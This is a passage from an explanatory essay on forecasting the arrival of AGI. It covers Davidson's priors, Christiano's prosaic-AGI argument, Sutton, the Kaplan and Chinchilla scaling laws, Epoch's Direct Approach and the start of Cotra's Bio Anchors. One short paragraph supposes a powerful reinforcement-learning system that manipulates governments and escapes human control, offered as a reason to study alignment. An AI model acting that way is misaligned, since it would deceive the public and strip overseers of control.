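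He started from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wanted to know how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past *n* days. Laplace's answer was (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It is the share of sunrises we get if we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. For AGI, each year is a trial, and the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 were all failures. The chance of success in the next year is then 1/66. To get the chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1:

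1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 65/81 ≈ 20%.

Laplace's rule would also have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Davidson concluded that the rule's initial probabilities are far too high, and that this still inflates the 20% figure somewhat.

His generalised rule lets the forecaster choose the starting point. If the probability of success on the first trial is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the probability for the next trial is

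*E*(*p*) = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Here *v* is the number of "virtual successes", and it controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials then fail. The probability falls to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten, because the forecaster with ten was much surer of the original figure.

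Davidson mostly used one virtual success, which simplifies the chance of AGI within the next *m* trials to *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case *N* = 2. Davidson's central choice was *N* = 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036.

Davidson chose 300 by looking at comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years to complete. This list is also biased by hindsight, because it leaves out projects that never succeeded. Davidson called all his arguments for the first-trial probability fairly weak, and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

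Davidson also tried other definitions of a trial. In one version, a trial is each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and in another, it is each 1% increase in the compute used to train the largest system. Under the second definition, a tenfold increase in compute contains about 231 trials. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, so many trials would take place before 2036, and this raised his estimates.

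| One trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For his overall forecast, Davidson gave each version an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Compute is the scarce input in the compute version, as it is in the toy forecast in the first section, but there is no threshold, so any 1% increase in compute might be enough.

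Davidson counted it as a strength that his method avoids claims that "X of Y key steps" have been completed. Epoch AI adds that his framework makes less sense for someone who knows what fraction of the work is done, and compares that situation to what the Median Group attempted. But his method also leaves out all direct evidence about how close AI is to the goal, which, as he acknowledged, some people consider the most important evidence.

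To check whether his results depended on treating AGI as something one lucky trial could produce, Davidson built models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. The chance of success per trial was very low in the early years, then rose to a peak and slowly declined. After a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because the person in isolation does not know how many steps remain, and it could be just one. Learning that AGI needs a series of insights therefore changes the forecast surprisingly little. Changing it much would require knowing how many insights are left, which is what the Median Group's *f* represents.

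The failures so far lower the estimate only slightly. With *N* = 300, the chance of AGI within 16 years is 5% before any research has happened and 4% after 64 years of failure. Davidson concluded that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mostly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

He also admitted that his near-term probabilities were too high, because the best systems of 2021 were far from AGI. The reason for that correction has weakened as systems have improved, but his calendar-year model cannot account for this. If 2026 ends without AGI, the model will give a probability of 1/370 for AGI in 2027, compared with 1/364 for 2021.

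## Christiano's argument that existing methods might suffice

Users of the Median Group's model have to guess what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. Two years before the group published it, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at Berkeley, considered the possibility that researchers had already found them all. In a November 2016 blog post, he used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that could replicate human behaviour without any "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works.

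If the share *f* is 1, the last section's formula gives a waiting time of zero years. But nobody could build AGI in 2016, so a forecaster who takes this possibility seriously has to measure something other than insights, such as computing power, data or engineering work.

### A route without discoveries

Christiano thought a large neural network could plausibly replicate human thinking that takes only a moment. Developers might then reach a human-level design by connecting the network to simple mechanisms for memory and attention. He expected they would most likely use reinforcement learning to train a superhuman version. He argued that researchers could already write code that might work, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment.

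Christiano saw no convincing argument that prosaic AGI was impossible, and he put the chance that people would build it at more than 10%. He thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of computing and data do surprisingly well compared with methods that require understanding how to think. In his view, someone in 1990 who had to describe a concrete way to build AGI could easily have given the same family of methods a 10–20% chance.

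Christiano's comparison with 1990 suffers from hindsight, as a list of past insights does, because he made it after neural networks had become the leading approach. Nobody yet knew whether they would lead to AGI. The general record of learning algorithms is better evidence, but Dreyfus could still have replied that success at narrower tasks need not lead to general intelligence. Even so, the 10% threshold is low, since rejecting Christiano's estimate would require being at least 90% sure that AGI would need a new idea about intelligence or would never arrive.

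### Possible, probable and worth planning for

Christiano argued that prosaic AGI is possible and that safety researchers should plan for it. Later readers often conflated these two claims with each other and with a third, that prosaic AGI is probable. Christiano did not argue that it was the most likely outcome, and he wrote that the absence of new ideas would be surprising.

To show why planning was needed, Christiano imagined an organisation run by reinforcement learning to maximise its profits. Its shareholders could benefit while they controlled its hardware and reward signal, but a sufficiently powerful version might manipulate governments or escape human control. Researchers had no workable way to train such a system to pursue what people actually want. Several approaches to alignment existed, but nobody knew how to code them or even which experiments to run. So Christiano thought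 making AGI safe would take new ideas even if building it did not.

He also thought researchers could start working on alignment immediately, because most of what they would learn while building prosaic AGI would not change the problem much. Suppose the right safety method depends on an unknown detail of the design, and the most likely version of that detail has probability *q*. A researcher who bets on that version will be right with probability *q*, so knowing the answer in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If *q* is 25%, the work would go at most four times faster, which is a significant gain but not a reason to wait.

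Timing strengthened the case, because Christiano saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years if prosaic AGI was possible. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI is prosaic and arrives within 15 years, and a 90% chance that it is of another kind and arrives later. An hour spent on the prosaic case then has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for an hour spent on all the others, so the 10% possibility can deserve slightly more attention than the other 90%. This result depends on the factor of ten, which Christiano based on a rough rule about diminishing returns.

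Christiano (2018) reprinted the argument in *Iterated Amplification*, a series of posts about one approach to alignment, under the heading "Problem statement", which describes it better than "forecast" would. Other researchers took up the planning claim in the same way. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compared ways of making AI safe "under the current machine learning paradigm". The comparison is useful even to someone who thinks that paradigm has only a modest chance of producing AGI.

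The claim became stronger after GPT-3. *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, equated prosaic AGI with adding more computing power to existing systems. It argued that if scaling kept working and the large laboratories adopted it, prosaic AGI was the most likely kind. One commenter put the chance that transformative AI would be prosaic at 80%, arguing that GPT-3 had practically guaranteed that developers would push the approach as far as it could go. That is a good reason to expect developers to test scaling thoroughly, but it is little evidence about whether scaling will work.

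Some people eventually used the term "prosaic alignment" as if it included a prediction. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* called it the most popular paradigm in the field and presented it as a theory of how people will train future systems.

### Understanding intelligence first

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley where Yudkowsky worked, thought the field needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. One model for what they wanted was minimax, a method for playing games such as chess. A minimax program considers each of its moves, assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. People can see why it chooses a move because they could reason the same way themselves. MIRI hoped to find equally clear principles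 for reasoning in general.

A neural network can perform well without providing such principles. For example, developers might train one to predict which mathematical statements are true and still not know how anyone should reason about an unproven statement. In MIRI's view, training the network would not have resolved their confusion. Christiano thought that the details of good reasoning might be as messy as biology, in which case a learning algorithm could find them more easily than a theorist could.

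McCarthy held that people cannot build AGI without an understanding that nobody has. MIRI mainly held that people cannot build it *safely* without that understanding. In July 2016 MIRI described a research programme for the case where advanced AI arrives fairly soon and develops fairly directly from existing machine learning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, Christiano said that MIRI's researchers seemed to consider aligning prosaic AGI "probably impossible". People who believe this need not expect AGI to come late, and they have more reason to worry if it comes early.

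Yudkowsky also doubted that existing training methods would work as smoothly as Christiano hoped. He expected serious practical trouble in reproducing human-level thinking with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters. If that were easy, he argued, generative adversarial networks, which learn to imitate data such as photographs, would have worked almost the first time researchers tried them, but they had been difficult to train. This was reasonable evidence that new methods need a lot of engineering, but engineers can often fix an unstable training method without learning anything new about intelligence.

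### What counts as a new idea?

Christiano's examples suggest that "no qualitatively new ideas" could include inventing things of the same general kind as existing methods, not only making existing systems larger. He listed model architectures, optimisation strategies and auxiliary objectives (extra training goals that help a network learn its main task) among the details people would discover while building prosaic AGI. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) likewise wanted safety methods that would continue to work "as the ingredients improve", so he did not expect the ingredients to stay the same.

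It is less clear whether Christiano would allow a new source of feedback. Iterated amplification, a technique he helped develop, is a useful test case. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) proposed it for tasks too complicated for people to demonstrate or score directly. Suppose a model can answer questions about one page of a book but not about a chapter. A person breaks a question about the chapter into questions about its pages, has the model answer those, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer by itself. Once the model can handle chapters, the person can use it in the same way to answer questions about the whole book.

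Amplification could be called prosaic because it uses an ordinary network and changes the parameters in an ordinary way. Only the source of the training examples is new, and it arguably reveals more about supervision than about intelligence. But if AGI has to do work that nobody can score, a larger network may still lack a method for creating the missing feedback, and more computing power would not have supplied the idea of breaking up the questions. In 2018 OpenAI had tried the technique only on toy algorithmic problems, so its results could not show whether AGI would need it. Even people who agree on the facts about amplification can disagree about whether an AGI that relied on it would be prosaic.

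Later definitions of prosaic AI were often narrower. AI Impacts summarised it as AI that looks like current systems, and one guide to AI safety described it as techniques already in use, scaled far enough. Under the guide's definition, a technique that would have refuted the hypothesis in 2016 can count as support for it ten years later, because by then it is in use. In 2025 an online commenter suggested attaching a date to the term for this reason. A dated version, such as "AGI from the techniques of November 2016", would be easier to test, though one would still have to decide how much a technique can change before it becomes a different one.

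Someone can expect machine learning to produce AGI and still think that an important discovery is missing. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of alignment, describes a future AGI that uses some of the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. It would be a form of machine learning, but one that nobody has invented yet.

### What Christiano said later

In spring 2021, Christiano was asked in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, how many ideas on the scale of the rectified linear unit (ReLU) stood between AI researchers and human-level AI. ReLU is a simple rule for a neuron's output that passes on positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It makes deep networks easier to train than the older S-shaped rule does, because the signal that adjusts the parameters fades less as it travels back through the layers.

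Christiano answered that the number was "probably 0". He thought there was a more than 50% chance that ideas such as ReLUs are best seen as multiplying the benefit of better hardware. On this view, training a system on tasks that require intelligence would eventually produce human-level ability, and such ideas would reduce the computation needed. This is a much stronger claim than the 10% he gave in 2016, although the question was not quite the same.

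He then guessed that hardware and software progress together still had to supply a factor of 10¹⁰, about 10⁵ from each. By this count, AGI needed the equivalent of perhaps five to ten more software ideas the size of ReLUs, though by another count it needed none. The two answers are consistent if the ideas save money but none of them is indispensable. Christiano called the factor of 10¹⁰ "pretty made-up" and noted that his answer might imply a much earlier date for AGI than he normally expected.

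His dated forecasts from the same year were more cautious. In a December 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he gave a 5–10% chance that AI would do most human work much faster and take over most jobs within ten years, about 25% within 20 years, and 50% within 40. By late 2023, according to Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, his figures were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He seems to have moved towards earlier dates, though the two forecasts may not have been for the same milestone. Both give the probability that advanced AI will arrive by any route, so they do not show how much of that chance he assigned to existing methods.

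### A probability and a price

Christiano's argument gave forecasters a way to separate what they could estimate from what they could not. Let *p* be the probability that existing methods would produce AGI with enough computing power. Then the chance of AGI by a given year is

If *p* is the chance that existing methods would produce AGI given enough computing, the chance of AGI by a given year is *p* × (chance that developers can afford the computing by then) + (1 − *p*) × (chance of AGI by then if it needs a discovery).

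If *p* is 10% and there is an even chance that the computing will be affordable by 2036, the first term is 5%. The forecast cannot be lower than that, even for someone with no opinion about when a discovery might come. If *p* is 50%, the minimum is 25%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why someone who wants to give AGI a very low probability has to argue that existing methods are unlikely to suffice or would cost too much, and not just that nobody can predict discoveries.

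If researchers can describe a training method, they can also estimate how much computing it needs, what that would cost and when someone might pay for it. They cannot make these estimates for a machine that depends on an unknown idea, although Davidson could still give such an idea a rough probability by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies.

The date implied by Christiano's 2021 guess depends heavily on what the forecaster counts. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as in the toy forecast in the first section, and algorithmic progress adds a factor of three, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. An increase by a factor of 10¹⁰ then takes about 8.5 years, until late 2029. But Christiano spoke of hardware progress, and someone asked whether he meant only cheaper computing or higher spending as well. If spending stays flat and hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 a year,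 effective compute grows only 4.5-fold a year with the same algorithmic progress, and the same increase takes about 15 years, until 2036.

In 2016 Christiano had not given even a made-up threshold. His argument was therefore hard to refute, since a defender could blame any disappointing system on too little computing. The omission also made it hard to credit him with later successes. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano should have made his predictions in advance, rather than just saying afterwards that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not surprised him. The complaint is fair if one reads the 2016 post as a forecast of language models. But Christiano had claimed only that a route without new ideas was likely enough to prepare for, and nobody could have tested that claim by waiting for a particular model.

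## The bitter lesson and the scaling laws

Christiano thought existing methods might produce AGI with enough computing power, but he had no measurement of how much they improved as computing power increased. In 2019, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a historical reason to expect that more computing power would keep helping. A year later, researchers mostly at OpenAI measured how much it helped language models, which gave forecasters a curve to extend.

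### Sutton's argument from history

The short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) cited four cases to argue that general methods that use a lot of computation had far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject.

Most chess researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. The machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search instead. The researchers complained, much as McCarthy did, that this was neither a general strategy nor how people play. Go researchers had also worked hard to avoid search, but the programs that succeeded 20 years later combined search with learning from games they played against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much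 more computation. Early vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, and were later outperformed by deep networks with much less built-in knowledge.

Sutton's explanation is that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but too slowly for researchers to notice within a typical project. Building human knowledge into their systems improves their results in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run, progress from this approach levels off, and other researchers overtake it by scaling up search or learning, the two techniques that Sutton thought could use any amount of computation.

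Sutton did not claim that any existing method would be enough for AGI, and he gave no date. His history also allows for new ideas, since he wrote that researchers had to find "a means" of using the extra computation. Learning from self-play was one such means, and the Median Group could reasonably have counted it as an insight. Sutton later came to doubt that language models were the right way to apply his lesson.

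Sutton's four cases are good evidence against relying on hand-built knowledge, as Lenat did with Cyc. They are weaker evidence that scaling will succeed on a new problem, because Sutton chose problems on which it had already succeeded. Even modern vision networks have some knowledge built in, such as the assumption that a useful pattern can appear anywhere in an image. A forecaster who accepts Sutton's argument still doesn't know how much improvement to expect from ten times the computation.

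### Measuring the effect of scale

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured this for the transformer. Their measure of performance was the model's loss on text it had not seen in training. This loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3.

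They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only one input limited performance, the loss followed a power law:

- *L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 for *N* parameters
- *L*(*D*) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 for *D* tokens of text
- *L*(*C*) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 for compute *C*, in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

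The exponents are small, so large increases in scale bring small improvements. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), which lowers it by about 5%. But the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and the design of the network made little difference. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. They found that the best model size grows with compute *C* as *C*^0.73 and the amount of text as *C*^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

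Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to fail eventually. Loss cannot fall to zero, because no one can predict every word of a text with certainty. The formulas also contradict each other at large scales, where the one for compute predicts a lower loss than the one for data allows. The researchers estimated that this contradiction begins at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and thought the formulas would fail at that point or earlier.

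### Why Chinchilla was smaller

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind were working near that scale and found that the advice on model size was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance between model size and the amount of training text in three ways, and concluded that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion, so that with ten times the compute, each should increase by a factor of about 3.2.

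Much of the disagreement came from the schedule for adjusting a network's parameters during training. Developers normally make large adjustments at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and read off the loss partway through a run, when the adjustments were still too large. The loss was therefore worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have achieved, which made training on little text look less effective than it was. This favoured smaller models trained on more text at small budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with budget than it does. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

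DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as the company's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On average, 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

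Hoffmann and colleagues put both inputs into one formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of text. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

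These values turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published graph. They found that the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made things worse. With the error corrected, the formula agreed with the other two methods:

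*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

### What ten times the compute buys

Applying the corrected formula to Chinchilla, and then to models with ten and 100 times the compute, gives these results:

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
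| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 2.7%. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. But no model can do better than *E*, which corresponds to 16.2%, so the last column is more informative. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the avoidable loss. Whether that third is worth ten times the money depends on what the model can do afterwards, which the formula doesn't predict.

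### A curve as evidence

Deep Blue's victory was impressive, but people who disagreed about AI could each fit a single result to their own view. A scaling law lets researchers predict how the next model will perform before they train it, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model about a quarter of Gopher's size would perform better for the same compute, and then trained one. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments that used no more than 0.1% of its compute.

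The curves also avoid a weakness of Moravec's chess record, which combined the effects of faster computers and better software. Kaplan and colleagues kept the method nearly constant while they varied its size, so they could attribute the improvement to scale. People who accepted this evidence came to give more weight to a smooth trend across many models, most of them unimpressive, than to anything a single model did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he realised in 2019, after the company's researchers discovered the scaling laws, that AGI might come much sooner than most people thought.

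Dreyfus's objection still applies, however, because the loss curve can't show whether better prediction of text leads to general intelligence.

### From loss to useful ability

Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They compared a falling loss to economic growth, which can be smooth even though no one can tell from the total which technologies people will invent. A small change in loss could likewise hide a large change in what a model can do.

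This can happen, for example, when a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. On a 50-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 0.5% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 61%. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see a sudden leap, although the improvement in each step could have been gradual.

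Ability in individual subjects can also fall while loss improves. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher but scored lower on four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. The average score over many subjects is easier to forecast than the score in any one subject.

By 2025, researchers had used scaling laws to predict test results in two stages. They fitted one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to the average error on 17 tests, which let them predict the average error of models trained with 20 times as much compute. This is useful to a developer planning the next model, but a forecaster interested in AGI may need to make predictions for models trained with at least 1,000 times as much compute. Most of this research has also concerned loss or multiple-choice questions rather than long tasks.

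Test scores pose another problem because they usually give easy and hard questions equal weight. Designers of school examinations have long had statistical methods for separating a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) describes an attempt to apply concepts from educational measurement to scaling laws. Better measurement should make the scaling curves more reliable, but people would still have to decide which score counts as AGI.

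Post-training further weakens the connection between loss and ability, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting web pages.

### Text and the limits of the curves

The Chinchilla result meant that text, as well as compute, was a scarce input. If model size and training text grow in equal proportion, four times the compute requires twice the text. Pre-training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with ten trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, roughly 150 times what Chinchilla used.

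Developers can train on the same text more than once, but in experiments with a fixed collection of 200 million tokens, the loss eventually started to rise when researchers repeated the text too often or made the model too large. Developers can also generate new text with existing models or spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning. Both approaches may work well, but the formula fitted to Chinchilla's training text does not predict how well.

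It is therefore hard to say simply whether the scaling laws still hold. The 2020 advice on model size proved wrong within two years, but the broader finding that loss falls smoothly with scale survived. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* still says that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. That is a looser claim than a fitted formula, and outsiders can't check the formula at the scales that now matter most because the leading companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models.

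The curves also have no accepted explanation. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is unclear why loss follows a power law, and looks for the reason by splitting the loss into components and checking which of them shrink as models grow. A good theory might show where the trend will stop. Without one, a forecaster who extends the trend by a factor of a million is assuming it will continue because it has so far.

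### Epoch's direct approach

In February 2023, Epoch researchers Barnett and Besiroglu turned such an extension into a forecast in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). Moravec had estimated AI's compute requirements from the brain, as had Ajeya Cotra in a 2020 report. Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to avoid this, and they called their method the direct approach because it gets the requirements from the scaling law itself.

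They assumed that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a person's, the model must be at least as competent as the person. They then asked how much of the work the expert would need to see to tell them apart. For example, suppose a chess grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to reliably tell a model's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end sooner, so the model is probably about as good as a grandmaster.

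The loss makes it possible to do a similar calculation for text. If *E* is the true unpredictability of text, then *L* − *E* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones. It is also roughly how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge about whether a person or the model wrote it. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure must reach odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln(9), or about 2.2, units of evidence. In a slightly simplified form, the number of tokens the judge needs is

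*k* = *s* × 2.2 / (*L* − *E*).

Here *s* is the slowdown factor, or how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. For Chinchilla, *L* − *E* is 0.157, so a perfect judge would need about 14 tokens. Epoch's median guess for *s* was 53, so a human judge would need about 740 tokens, or a page or so.

Epoch chose scientific research as the task that would make AI transformative. Guided by the length of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, it gave *k* a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens. To reach it, *L* − *E* must fall to about 0.0055, or 1/28 of Chinchilla's value. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss, so this takes roughly eight tenfold increases, for a total of around 10³² FLOP.

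That figure uses the corrected formula. The same calculation with the original Chinchilla fit, which Epoch used, gives more than 10³⁴ FLOP, so an error in fitting a curve can change the answer by a factor of more than 100. It would also be hard to confirm that a model had reached the target, because the standard error of *E* is 0.03, more than five times the remaining gap.

Barnett and Besiroglu treated the requirement as an upper limit, because a machine may not need to imitate people to match them. A Go program, for example, can beat every human while playing in a style that experts easily recognise as inhuman. Epoch therefore lowered its estimates, reducing a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP to about 10³². In a comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett centred his own estimate on 10³² FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders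 of magnitude.

### From compute to a date

The rest of the model works like the toy forecast in the first section, but with probability distributions in place of single numbers. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates effective compute by multiplying projected spending on a training run by the FLOP each dollar will buy and by expected algorithmic progress. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of these calculations in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then.

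According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the version of the Direct Approach model that Epoch released in May 2023 had a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and gave a 70% chance by 2050. Epoch then added its adjustment for the upper limit and raised its estimates of how fast spending would grow and algorithms would improve, but did not change the scaling law. The latest published results have a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The model also gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, so its failure to arrive by then was an outcome with a 90% chance under the model.

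These showed what would follow if past trends in spending, hardware and algorithms continued, and Epoch warned that they were not its authors' overall views. Besiroglu told a journalist that researchers at Epoch tended to expect slower progress than the model projected. Barnett had introduced the method in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, where he wrote that it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, though he thought existing models were probably worse.

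Barnett's exchanges with readers help explain the caution. He agreed with one reader who pointed out that science requires looking at the world, not only at text. He was mainly trying to predict when language models could reason reliably over long sequences, and he called it questionable to assume that transformative AI would follow. This is a serious gap in the argument, because a model could write a convincing paper around invented measurements and an expert who saw only the paper might never notice.

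Readers also objected that the scaling law came from general web text. A model's average loss can fall because it gets better at predicting advertisements, with no improvement in science. And an important paper contains something earlier papers did not, so a model that imitates the existing literature perfectly might still not produce one. Barnett replied that language models already wrote original poems, which shows that they can produce new text but not that they can make discoveries. He had no scaling data for scientific work and hoped someone would later supply it.

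At least part of the method can be tested. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested measuring the slowdown factor by asking people to distinguish human text from a model's. One reader tried a rough version and judged that ChatGPT could pass for human in a tweet and probably a short blog post, but not in a research paper. From this, the reader estimated a slowdown factor of 25 to 75, close to Epoch's guess.

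The method's largest uncertainty may be whether passing the compute requirement would bring transformative AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions, estimated some of the quantities that the model uses. With the superforecasters' answers as inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked for that probability directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. For the experts, the two figures were 65% and 16%. The two groups may not have worked out what their own estimates implied, or they may have expected enough compute to become available without bringing transformative AI.

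## Cotra's biological anchors report

Barnett and Besiroglu's direct approach was an alternative to forecasts based on the brain, of which Ajeya Cotra's is the best known. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated her report as a draft in 2020, and it soon became known as Bio Anchors. She asked when someone could afford to train a mind, whereas Moravec had mainly asked when computers would be fast enough to run one. Training takes vastly more computing than running.

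Cotra's report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the report, she described transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster than before. The forecast has four inputs: the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms reduce that need, the price of computing, and how much someone is willing to spend. When she posted the *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and did not represent the foundation's view.

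### From a brain to a training run

Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computing power from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten (2022), the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as roughly one FLOP. That gives 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The central estimate is ten times Moravec's last figure.

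An artificial network might use computing power less efficiently than a brain does. To guess how much less, Cotra compared other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as solar panels with leaves and dialysis machines with kidneys. She also compared AI programs with animals of similar computing power, and settled on an estimate that the network would need ten times as much as a brain. It would then need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and about 10¹⁵ parameters, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3.

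Years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relayed an argument from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most comparisons like the one with kidneys would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. They therefore contain little information about how good learning algorithms were in 2020, which is what Cotra needed to know.

The next step is to work out how much training such a network needs. Cotra multiplied three quantities:

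training compute = FLOP per second × effective horizon length × number of data points.

Effective horizon length is Cotra's term for how much experience a model needs before it gets one useful piece of feedback. The horizon is short if a network can learn to write books by learning to write good sentences, and long if it can learn only by finishing a whole book and finding out whether the book is good.

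The report's median was 22 trillion data points, according to a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a later post by Cotra. With a horizon of one second, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 1 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A horizon of one hour raises this to 8 × 10³², and a horizon of one year to 7 × 10³⁶. Cotra did not know which horizon was right, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons (roughly minutes, hours and years).

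She then added three anchors that do not depend on choosing a horizon for a brain-sized network:

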